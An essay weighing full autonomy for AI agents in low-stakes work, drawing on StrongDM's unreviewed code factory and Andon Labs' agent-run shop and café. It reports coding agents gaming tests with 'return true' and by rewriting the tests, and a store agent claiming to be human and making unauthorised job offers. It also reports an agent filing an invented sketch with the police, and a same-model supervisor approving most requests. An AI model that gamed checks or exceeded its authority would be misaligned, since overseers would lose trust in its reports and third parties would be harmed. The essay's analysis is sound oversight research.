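### Whether stakes belong to the task or the permissions

The stakes of an agent's work depend on both its permissions and its task, so a label such as "customer service" or "small code fixes" doesn't establish that the work is low-stakes. The email assistant's stakes fall when its owner moves the password resets elsewhere, even though its task stays the same. Two agents can have the same permission to email customers, but a message to the wrong person does much more damage if the agent is sending medical test results than if it is confirming teapot orders.

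The task determines how people come to rely on the agent's work, whom its errors affect and how soon people notice them, while permissions limit how bad its worst action can be. Operators should probably start with the permissions, because a limit enforced outside the agent still holds if they misjudge how the agent will behave. Rathbun's operator considered only the task and missed the worst outcome. But tight permissions wouldn't have helped the retailer's customers, because the agent was always allowed to refuse a refund.

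An operator also has to reassess whether work is low-stakes whenever the agent's task or access changes. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to £50, and the owner, tired of copying customers' emails across, connects it to the main business inbox. The refund limit stays the same, but the agent can now also read password-reset emails for the shop's accounts with its bank and both suppliers.

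## The argument for full autonomy in low-stakes domains

Suppose the kitchenware shop's owner disconnects the agent from the main inbox, so that it sees only a returns form. The payment company caps each refund at £50 and each day's total at £200, and customers can write to the owner if the agent turns them down. The case for letting this agent work without human review has four premises and a conclusion:

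1. The harm the agent can do is small, and something outside the agent limits the total.
2. Review costs more than the losses it prevents.
3. Automated checks and narrow permissions catch most of the remaining errors.
4. The people exposed to those errors have accepted the risk.
5. So the operator should stop reviewing the agent's decisions in this domain.

Supporters mostly defend parts of the argument for full autonomy. Feng and colleagues recommend their level four, where the user only clears obstacles and approves consequential actions, for work with many lower-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level five may outweigh its benefits in most cases. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani argues more generally that operators should give an agent only as much autonomy as they can easily and reliably verify.

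### Testing the premises

An agent that doesn't keep to its job can do far more harm than the job suggests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The list doesn't show how often agents fail in this way. The premise still holds if the stakes are judged by what the agent's access allows, because the refund agent can't pay out more than £200 a day however badly it behaves.

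Many operators who think their agent's work is low-stakes won't have checked whether it is. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate agents' actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2, with almost the same autonomy scores. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades used real money. If they did, an operator who relied on those scores would treat trading as only slightly riskier than sending reminders.

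The premise about cost depends on the formula for when a check is worthwhile, which counts only the harm that a refusal prevents. But reviewers also learn how the work is going, which they may need to know later. HumanLayer, a software company, stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. According to *Why Software Factories Fail* (Horthy, 2026), the company eventually met a fault that better prompts couldn't fix, and an engineer had to look for it in code that people had stopped reading months earlier, while the service was down. Osmani calls the gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands "comprehension debt".

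That debt can still be worth taking on. Suppose a team ships 30 changes a day, each of which would take ten minutes to read. Skipping that review saves 400 hours over four months, or 80 working days. If an engineer then needs two weeks (80 hours) to relearn the code during an outage, the team is still 320 hours ahead, worth $19,200 at $60 an hour. Skipping review was a mistake only if the outage cost more than that, which it easily could for a service with paying customers. The objection barely applies to the shop, because nobody needs to understand last month's refunds to handle today's.

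Whether automated checks can replace human review depends on what they check. Osmani would let an agent run unattended only if the check is cheap to run, runs often and is hard to fake. A £50 ceiling meets all three conditions. A model that judges whether a photograph shows a broken teapot may be cheap and quick, but a customer can fool it with someone else's photograph. Automated reviewers also tend to miss violations of rules they haven't been given, as Yang and colleagues found with coding agents.

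The usual reply is to combine the two kinds of check. Vorwerck says that at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright and the automated reviewer judges only the rest. This limits the damage from a wrong judgement but does not make the reviewer more accurate. The premise is therefore more convincing about large losses than about small mistakes, which is acceptable if those mistakes do little harm.

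Acceptance of risk is the weakest premise in many real cases. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* considers a customer who asks how a company built its software and learns that agents wrote it and other agents tested it. The answer is true, but the customer has no standard for judging whether it is good enough. The contract won't help, since it probably contains the same disclaimers companies used when people wrote and read every line.

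An operator can partly avoid the problem by bearing the losses. If the shop promises to repay any customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, and adds £10 for the trouble, customers risk little more than the time it takes to write an email. That promise wouldn't have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, because money doesn't restore a reputation. To guard against that kind of harm, the operator can restrict whom the agent contacts. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people, although it approves most other work.

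Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly too far. They show that checking every decision isn't worth the effort, but reading a small sample lets an operator find mistakes that the agent keeps repeating. Suppose an agent answers 2,000 emails a day and makes the same mistake in 5% of them. A manager who spends perhaps 20 minutes a day reading 20 replies, and recognises the mistake in half the replies that contain it, has a 92% chance of finding it within five working days. The operator should stop sampling only if something else, such as the bank totals, would reveal the same mistake about as quickly.

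### StrongDM's software team

StrongDM, whose software controls which people can reach which of a company's systems, has made the fullest attempt to replace human review with automated checks. In July 2025 it set up a team of three engineers, including co-founder Justin McCarthy, who were not to write any code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's second rule, that people must not review the code either. The engineers specify what the software should do, and agents write, test and rewrite the code until it meets the specification.

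#### Scenarios the agents can't see

At first the agents cheated. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing "return true", which reports success whatever the program has done. It could also rewrite the test, because programmers normally store tests alongside the code.

The team switched to "scenarios", which describe something a user would do from start to finish. One might follow a new employee who asks for access to a shared folder, gets it, and loses it on leaving the company. The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't read or change them. A model judges the results. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the fraction of runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user.

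*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026) describes a visit to the team in October 2025. Running these tests on real services would soon have hit usage limits and might have caused damage, so the team had agents build working imitations of six services that its software connects to, including the messaging service Slack and the login service Okta. The agents worked from each service's public documentation, and the team wanted every imitation to work with the popular software libraries written for the real service. In the imitation Slack, many simulated new employees introduced themselves and then asked for access to other systems.

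StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way, including failures too dangerous to cause in a live service. Work continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing, according to StrongDM's *The Principles*.

#### What it costs

McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. At $60 an hour, $1,000 would pay for nearly 17 hours of human review a day, or about two full-time reviewers per engineer. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI spending also covers writing the code, but it suggests that thorough automated checking isn't necessarily cheap.

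Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a smaller team, where two people ship more than 30 changes a day through layers of automated checks. They consistently spend more on running those checks than on AI.

#### What the tests may miss

McCarthy's account includes no count of defects and no comparison with code that people had reviewed, so outsiders have little basis for judging the code's quality. Some have read the code the team released. In the Hacker News discussion *Building Attractor*, one programmer spent a few minutes on a few files and found errors that the program silently ignored, along with an 800-line block that should have been a separate function. The programmer wasn't certain any of these were bugs. A member of the team thanked them, promised to set agents to work on the problems, and conceded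 that human experts could still beat the models in general.

A scenario test could easily miss those faults, because a user might never notice them. Horthy argues that this weakness is general, because developers train coding models largely by rewarding them for passing tests, and a test doesn't measure how hard the code will be to change next year. Adding more testing agents won't fix this if they can't recognise hard-to-maintain code either. Horthy admits that existing benchmarks can't prove this and that the argument rests on experience.

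Stanford Law School raises a different concern, that models that write code and models that judge it may share blind spots. Human testers are useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. Kim and colleagues compared 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, which lends the concern some support.

Hiding the scenarios may also become less effective the more they are used. If agents revise their code until it passes the hidden scenarios, each failure gives them a hint about what the scenarios contain. After enough rounds, a pass may show only that the code suits those particular scenarios.

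The satisfaction score can hide a serious fault too. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and all of them work except one, in which employees who leave the company always keep their access. The score would be 98%. That might be excellent for a shop's website, but for software that controls access, the one failure could matter more than the 49 successes.

StrongDM builds security software, so its work isn't low-stakes. Willison remarks that security software is the last thing anyone would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code. If hidden scenarios are good enough for that work, they are probably good enough for a shop's website, and they might be good enough for the website even if they aren't for security software.

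A long record from the original team would help settle this, but there may never be one. Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). By June, two of the three engineers had left to found Software Dark Factories Inc, which helps other companies work the same way, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A* (2026). Few other teams have publicly gone as far. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, agents write about 70% of the company's code changes, and its people still skim at least 80% of those.

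### Saving attention for decisions that matter

People can read only so much, and PostHog's engineers are spreading their attention thinly. Osmani argues that producing and testing code now takes almost no effort, while human judgement is still scarce. Osmani would therefore have people review a 200-line plan instead of the 2,000 lines of code that result, but still read any code where a mistake would be serious and only a person could catch it.

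In February 2026 Anthropic made a related argument to policymakers. It recommended against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. It bases this on its observation that experienced Claude Code users shift from approving actions to interrupting the agent.

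Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if rules let them work freely. Its recommendation is also narrower than the case for full autonomy. Anthropic opposes requiring human approval for every action, but it assumes that someone is watching and can step in, whereas the owner of an unreviewed refund agent isn't watching.

Anthropic points out that the agent can also stop itself. Claude Code stops to ask its user a question over twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and these questions outnumber people's interruptions. These stops would let an operator save attention for the cases the agent finds difficult. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask.

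Operators may also spend the attention they save on something other than the important decisions. Participants in Yan's study who saw fewer prompts didn't block a larger share of the bad actions. An owner who stops reading £40 refunds and spends the time choosing new teapots may have made a good decision, but the owner isn't reviewing anything else more carefully as a result.

### Work that nobody could review or afford

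Some work arrives too quickly for people to review. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that developers can now generate code far faster than their teams can review it, and that Anthropic has launched a set of agents to review it. The two people at Accidentally in Code added 931 changes to their software in November 2026, up from 31 in April. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken 155 hours, or nearly all of one person's working month.

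They needed four urgent fixes to the live software that month, only one of them for a defect. In August, when they were presumably still improving their checks, they needed seven for defects. These are good results for so many changes, although the figures include only faults that somebody noticed and considered urgent.

Volume alone is a poor reason to give up review, however. Knight Capital's faulty software was more dangerous because it traded far too fast for anyone to approve each order. If people can't keep up with an agent's work, the operator needs to set strong limits on the agent or give it less work. Feng and colleagues give a better reason for leaving people out in special cases. Some information may be so complex that users would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. An operator would have to show this for the specific task by comparing results with and without the user's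 corrections.

Cost can have the same effect as volume. Accidentally in Code observes that small teams can now build the kind of layered checks that only large organisations with specialist staff used to have. The shop's owner might similarly want to offer refunds in the evening. Staffing the service for four hours a night at £15 an hour would cost £420 a week. An agent that wrongly paid two £40 refunds a week would lose the shop £80. Without an unreviewed agent, the shop would realistically have no evening service.

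That comparison is fair only if the customers are better off too. A customer who gets a correct refund at eleven at night benefits, but one whose claim the agent wrongly rejects may be worse off than if the shop had been closed, because they may give up instead of writing again in the morning. The owner could easily fix this by letting the agent grant refunds on its own but leaving every refusal for the morning.

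### Learning from agents that run alone

Letting an agent run unattended can also reveal failures that supervision hides. An owner who corrects every wrong refund before it goes out learns that the agent makes mistakes, but not whether it would have noticed and repaired them, or what it would have done next, such as copying the mistake into its notes. Companies have let AI run experimental shops partly to find out such things.

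Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. It says that many of its findings about how people use agents could not have come from pre-release tests. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the employees could still intervene.

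Somebody has to study the records of an unattended run to learn from it. Keeping them isn't enough, as Anthropic's late discovery of one of its models' break-ins showed. An operator who reads the records afterwards is auditing the agent, so the most informative experiments are not fully autonomous in the strict sense. An operator can also learn a lot without risking real customers. Feng and colleagues think fully autonomous agents may be justified in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world. StrongDM's imitation services are an example of such an environment.

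### How small permissions grow

The shop's owner might start with a £50 ceiling and raise it by 20% after every month without trouble. No increase would look reckless, because each new limit would be close to one that had worked. But within a year the ceiling would be nearly £450, and the owner would never have decided that a refund that large needs no review.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalization of deviance". An organisation relaxes a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed rule becomes normal. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) notes that people have partly blamed this process for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI. Companies that have escaped serious harm from prompt injection may become careless in the same way.

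Requiring approval for everything doesn't prevent this. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes "permission laundering", in which people tire of approving actions and give an agent far more access than its work needs. Many Claude Code users turned off all permission checks when the only other choice was to answer constant prompts. People have less reason to turn off every check if they can exempt harmless actions.

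Wider permissions can also be justified. Employers give people more responsibility as they prove themselves, and an operator who never did so with an agent would waste much of its value. Osmani suggests that autonomy should depend on how well people can verify and undo the work. By that standard, an agent may deserve more autonomy when changing payment software that has strong tests and is easy to roll back than when writing documentation for which nobody can establish the right answer. The shop's owner could apply the same idea by recalculating the worst possible loss before each increase, instead of comparing the new limit with the old one.

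### What a clean record can prove

An owner who raises the ceiling after a quiet month is treating that month as evidence. How much it proves depends mostly on the number of refunds. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each one, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* refunds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the result is

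*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record that long would occur less than one time in twenty. For a shop with 42 refunds a week, the bound falls slowly:

| Time without a failure | Refunds | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 42 | 7% |
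| 10 weeks | 420 | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 2,184 | 0.14%, or 1 in 728 |
| 14 years | 30,576 | 0.01%, or about 1 in 10,000 |

A year without mistakes is enough to show that the shop can afford £40 mistakes. At one in 728 refunds, they would cost it about 5p per refund. But if the agent could also leak the customer list, at a cost of £20,000, the same record would be consistent with an average loss of up to £27 per refund. The true figure may be far lower, but a year is too short to show that.

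The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure, but an agent that nobody reviews can easily build up an excellent record because nobody is looking for its mistakes. If the owner notices only a share *s* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*s* × *n*). An owner who notices 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, could see no failures in a year even if the true failure rate were 1%.

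The record also doesn't cover cases that haven't come up. Suppose one request in 5,000 comes from a skilled fraudster, and the agent pays every one of them. The shop has a 65% chance of getting no such request in a year, so its record would probably look perfect even though the agent has no defence against this fraud. A new version of the model may also behave differently, in which case the count should start again from zero.

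Pooling records can help. A hundred shops with the same agent would handle 30,000 refunds in just over seven weeks, and some of them would probably meet the fraudster. With StrongDM's method, a team could complete 30,000 runs in ten hours, at 3,000 scenarios an hour, but the bound would then apply only to the situations in the scenarios. If none includes a fraudster, the team would learn nothing about how the agent handles one, even from a million clean runs.

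A limit enforced outside the agent works whether or not the agent has a clean record. But once the owner raises the £200 daily cap because the year went well, they are relying on that record to keep the extra money safe, and 2,184 refunds of up to £50 are poor evidence about who will ask for £450.

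## Shops and cafés run by agents

Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has let agents manage whole businesses on budgets it could afford to lose. These businesses are the closest thing so far to a live trial of full autonomy in low-stakes work, though Andon Labs has a stake in the outcome. The company calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" in *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform on which other people can hand their businesses over to agents.

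### Project Vend

Andon Labs began with a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs an imaginary vending machine business. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

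The shop lost money. Anthropic traces the steepest loss to a large purchase of metal cubes, which had become a craze among its staff and which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Claudius often quoted prices without looking anything up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but began offering them again within days. For a day or so, it claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders.

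Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to check the price and delivery time before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

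Claudius may not deserve all the credit, because its customers had also grown tired of pressing it for discounts. It set prices and made promises to customers without approval, but Anthropic still gave it no means of paying, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything.

Some of those promises were bad. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents running the shop drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would have owed only $140 if the January price had risen to $1, but a 1958 US law bans contracts of this kind for onions. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to recruit that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Staff also voted on a name for an agent that would be chief executive of the business.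 An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for it. After a further proposal to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

People stepped in each time. A colleague who knew about the onion law told the agents, another questioned the job offer, and the project's overseers took back control from Mihir. A spending limit would not have stopped the onion contract or the job offer, because both were small. An ordinary shop might have no customer who knew the law and was willing to mention it.

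### A supervisor built on the same model

To make Claudius more disciplined, Anthropic gave it a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently.

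Cutting discounts by 80% while tripling refunds may have saved nothing. For example, a shop that gives 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 in a month gives up $700. If it instead gives 20 discounts and 30 refunds of the same sizes, it still gives up $700. Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money in spite of Cash.

Its explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. How much that costs is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *p* be the chance that either agent accepts a bad deal, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes. The share of the worker's bad deals that the supervisor stops is then

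(1 − *p*) × (1 − ρ)

If the worker and supervisor agents each accept a fifth of bad deals and their mistakes are independent, the supervisor stops 80% of the bad deals the worker accepts. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, it stops 32%, and if they always make the same mistakes, it stops none. The two agents made the same mistake with the onion contract, since neither saw anything wrong with it.

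A shared model probably isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code also checks the work of Anthropic's own models, and it stopped most dangerous commands. But it answered a narrow question and, at least in an earlier version, could not see the agent's explanations. Cash, by contrast, discussed strategy with Claudius all day and sometimes all night, when the conversation drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". A supervisor that sees all the worker's arguments is more likely to agree with them. Anthropic didn't try a manager built on another company's model, so its results don't distinguish between the two causes.

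A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, helped more. Anthropic credits the clear division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Dividing work this way doesn't require one agent to notice another's mistakes.

### Andon Market in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop. It gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude, a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The founders signed a three-year lease. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna then designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay.

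Luna hired hastily. Its interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and the agent did most of the talking and made offers to half of the candidates, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco, shop run by artificial intelligence*. Luna also didn't begin by explaining that it was an AI, and candidates who didn't know that can't have agreed to the risk of working for one.

Luna then failed to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026), though Moneywise says this happened on the second day. Later that month, its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

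Thirteen days after Andon Market opened, its agent, Luna, published a post about its independence, *On Running a Real Business*. The post lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the staff schedule, all made without a person's approval. Luna referred broken tools and uncertain strategy questions to what it called the Board. An agent's description of its own work is weak evidence, and a reporter from the news site SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, came away believing that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. The two accounts may describe different decisions.

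Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. In September it was about $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon, and had to order a can of soda from Luna by phone because the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it.

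The shop's true losses may be larger than the fall in its balance. The podcaster Malcolm Werchota puts the rent at $7,500 a month. If that is right, five months' rent would come to $37,500, nearly the whole fall in the balance, and the shop also had stock, renovation and wage costs. Andon Labs probably paid some of these costs separately.

#### The employee who was late for 17 shifts

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, which the company believed no AI manager had done before. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own staff handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, with possible dismissal if the lateness continued. At that rate, the third late arrival would be expected by about the fourth shift.

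Luna had lost track of the handbook. It formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, summarising a report in The Decoder. Eventually someone at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", which hinted at the answer. Luna still recommended only a formal warning. *And finally… misanthropic*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that it agreed to a dismissal after the person told it about earlier warnings and prompted it again. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

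So the decision was not fully autonomous at any stage. The prompting also doesn't match the company's stated policy of intervening only when Luna decides something illegal or unethical, because tolerating lateness is neither. Andon Labs later replayed the case with other models. It reports in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) that the most advanced models reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated. If the replays included the same prompting, they show how a model responds when someone raises the problem, but not whether it would have noticed the problem unprompted.

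The people who worked there seem to have had little reason to fear harsh treatment from their boss. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that one worker called it the easiest job they had ever had and was more worried about Luna's failure to make money.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. It is managed by another agent, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Baristas make the coffee, and Mona handles nearly everything else. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

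The daily ordering went badly. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Associated Press' *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that on some days it ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the egg order and of the "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

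By mid-May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, and less than $5,000 of its budget was left. The odd orders of napkins, gloves and tinned tomatoes probably account for only a few hundred dollars of the spending. Andon Labs pointed to setup costs, which would have been a one-time expense.

Six months later, the café still wasn't making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona cost at least as much to run as the café took in. If a typical customer spends $10, the café now takes in less than $100 a day, compared with about $200 in its first month. That wouldn't cover the baristas' wages even if Mona cost nothing to run and never made a mistake. Better ordering would save some money, but the café mainly needs more customers.

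### Why the agents forget

A model can work only with the text in its context window, which is too small to hold months of orders and messages. As new text arrives, the program running the agent has to drop or condense older text. Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, said the café over-ordered because the records of earlier orders were no longer in Mona's context window.

That explains the repeated orders, and perhaps the missed bread deadlines, but it doesn't explain the eggs well. Mona could have avoided that mistake by knowing what equipment the kitchen had and what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven, without remembering any earlier order. A larger memory would help only if somebody had recorded the kitchen's equipment in it.

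Luna's case was different because the handbook still existed and a search found it, but the agent had no reason to look until a person brought up the rule. Saving a rule is therefore not enough, and something also has to remind the agent of it at the right moment.

A simple program could have done the same job by counting late arrivals in the shop's clock-in system and sending Luna the relevant rule after the third, so that nobody had to remember it. Project Vend's improved inventory system worked this way. Claudius had been selling items at a loss, and the new system always showed it the purchase price without it having to look it up. For an operator who wants to stop reviewing, a program like this is probably a better choice than a second agent, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But it works only for facts that someone has realised the agent will need.

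### Whether people could run a vending machine better

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The article also reports that he thought AI could already run a vending company, but would need perhaps two more years to run a company like Walmart and five for health care.

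Petersson said at the same event that agents do best in simple businesses, and that shops and cafés are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators. A vending machine has no staff to schedule and no shop door to unlock, so the losses in San Francisco and Stockholm don't refute the claim about vending.

But little published evidence supports the claim. The second phase of Project Vend showed an agent improving on its own earlier results, but nobody ran the same fridge for a few months with a human manager to compare. A comparison would also have to count the help the agent got from people, who stocked the shelves, approved the purchases and rescued it from bad deals. Anthropic concluded in December 2025 that Claudius was "not quite" ready for an ordinary workplace. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a machine in their own office, they talked the agent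 into giving away its entire stock.

Agents may have become harder to fool since then. Before the June conference, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to trick a newer agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it had dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before, and the supplies arrived in time. An agent that can keep a fridge stocked may still struggle on a busy day, and a human buyer would probably have asked for help sooner.

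### Which decisions nobody checked, and who paid

The agents had different powers in each business, and the losses didn't all fall on the people who had set up the experiments.

| Business | Decisions apparently made without a prior human check | Where people decided or stepped in | Who carried the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Prices, discounts, promises to customers | Purchases of stock; the onion contract, the job offer and the false election | The companies running the experiment |
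| Andon Market | Stock orders, prices, opening hours, staff schedules, choice of staff | The lease, broken tools, the dismissal | Andon Labs; also job candidates who weren't told they were talking to an AI |
| Stockholm café | Food and supply orders, hiring, messages to staff, the permit application | Baristas objected to unusable supplies after Mona had ordered them | Andon Labs; also baristas, suppliers and the police, who lost time |

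The financial results mostly support the argument for autonomy. Fixed budgets limited losses to sums that Andon Labs had chosen to risk, and losing money isn't in itself a reason to bring back human review. Paying a person $60 an hour to read Mona's orders for half an hour a day would cost about $900 a month, probably more than the napkins, gloves and tomatoes cost in total. A rule that blocked unusually large orders would have been much cheaper.

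A budget doesn't limit everything an agent can commit its operator to. The lease on Andon Market, at $7,500 a month, would come to $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's budget. The founders signed it themselves, but an agent that can sign contracts with suppliers or offer people jobs can create debts that a card limit won't prevent. Who would have to honour those contracts and job offers is a legal question.

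The case for autonomy in low-stakes work is weakest on whether the people exposed to mistakes had accepted the risk. Mona applied to the Swedish police for the outdoor seating permit with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of Willison's criticism. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* reports that it also often messaged baristas outside their working hours. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported lower pay for women at Andon Market, although a gap among two or three employees reveals little about its cause. A bank balance doesn't show these problems, but an operator could prevent many of them with little effort by requiring human approval for applications to public authorities,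 which are rare, while letting the agent order bread without review.

The staff also protected these businesses. An agent can order 120 eggs, but it needs a person to cook them, and that person can ignore its instructions. To avoid leaving the shop floor unattended, a clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost like "running the store, and then there's an AI that has a checklist". Few software agents can count on this protection, and the one at PocketOS had no employee who could ignore its decisions because it carried them out itself.

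Three businesses are also too few to show how often something goes badly wrong. If none of them suffers a disaster, the chance of one per business could still be as high as 63%, by the same reasoning that limits what we can conclude from any clean record. Counting decisions instead of businesses helps a little. If Luna makes 30 decisions a day, it made about 4,500 in its first five months, and a clean record over that time would rule out only disasters that happen more often than about once every 50 days. One company designed all three businesses and changed the models along the way, and some customers came to see the AI or to trick it. Researchers and journalists were watching, so serious mistakes were more likely to be discovered than in an ordinary shop.

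Lukas Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. Andon Labs could try the reverse with its vending machines by giving a person the same budget, stock and customers as the AI for six months. It could then compare how many hours other people spend helping each manager.

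## What the law requires and who answers for the agent

If Mona chose the Stockholm café's baristas without anyone at Andon Labs checking, it made a kind of decision that EU law restricts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, such as rejecting a job applicant. The article gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that this right works as a ban, so it applies even if nobody objects.

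The ban has three exceptions. An organisation can leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

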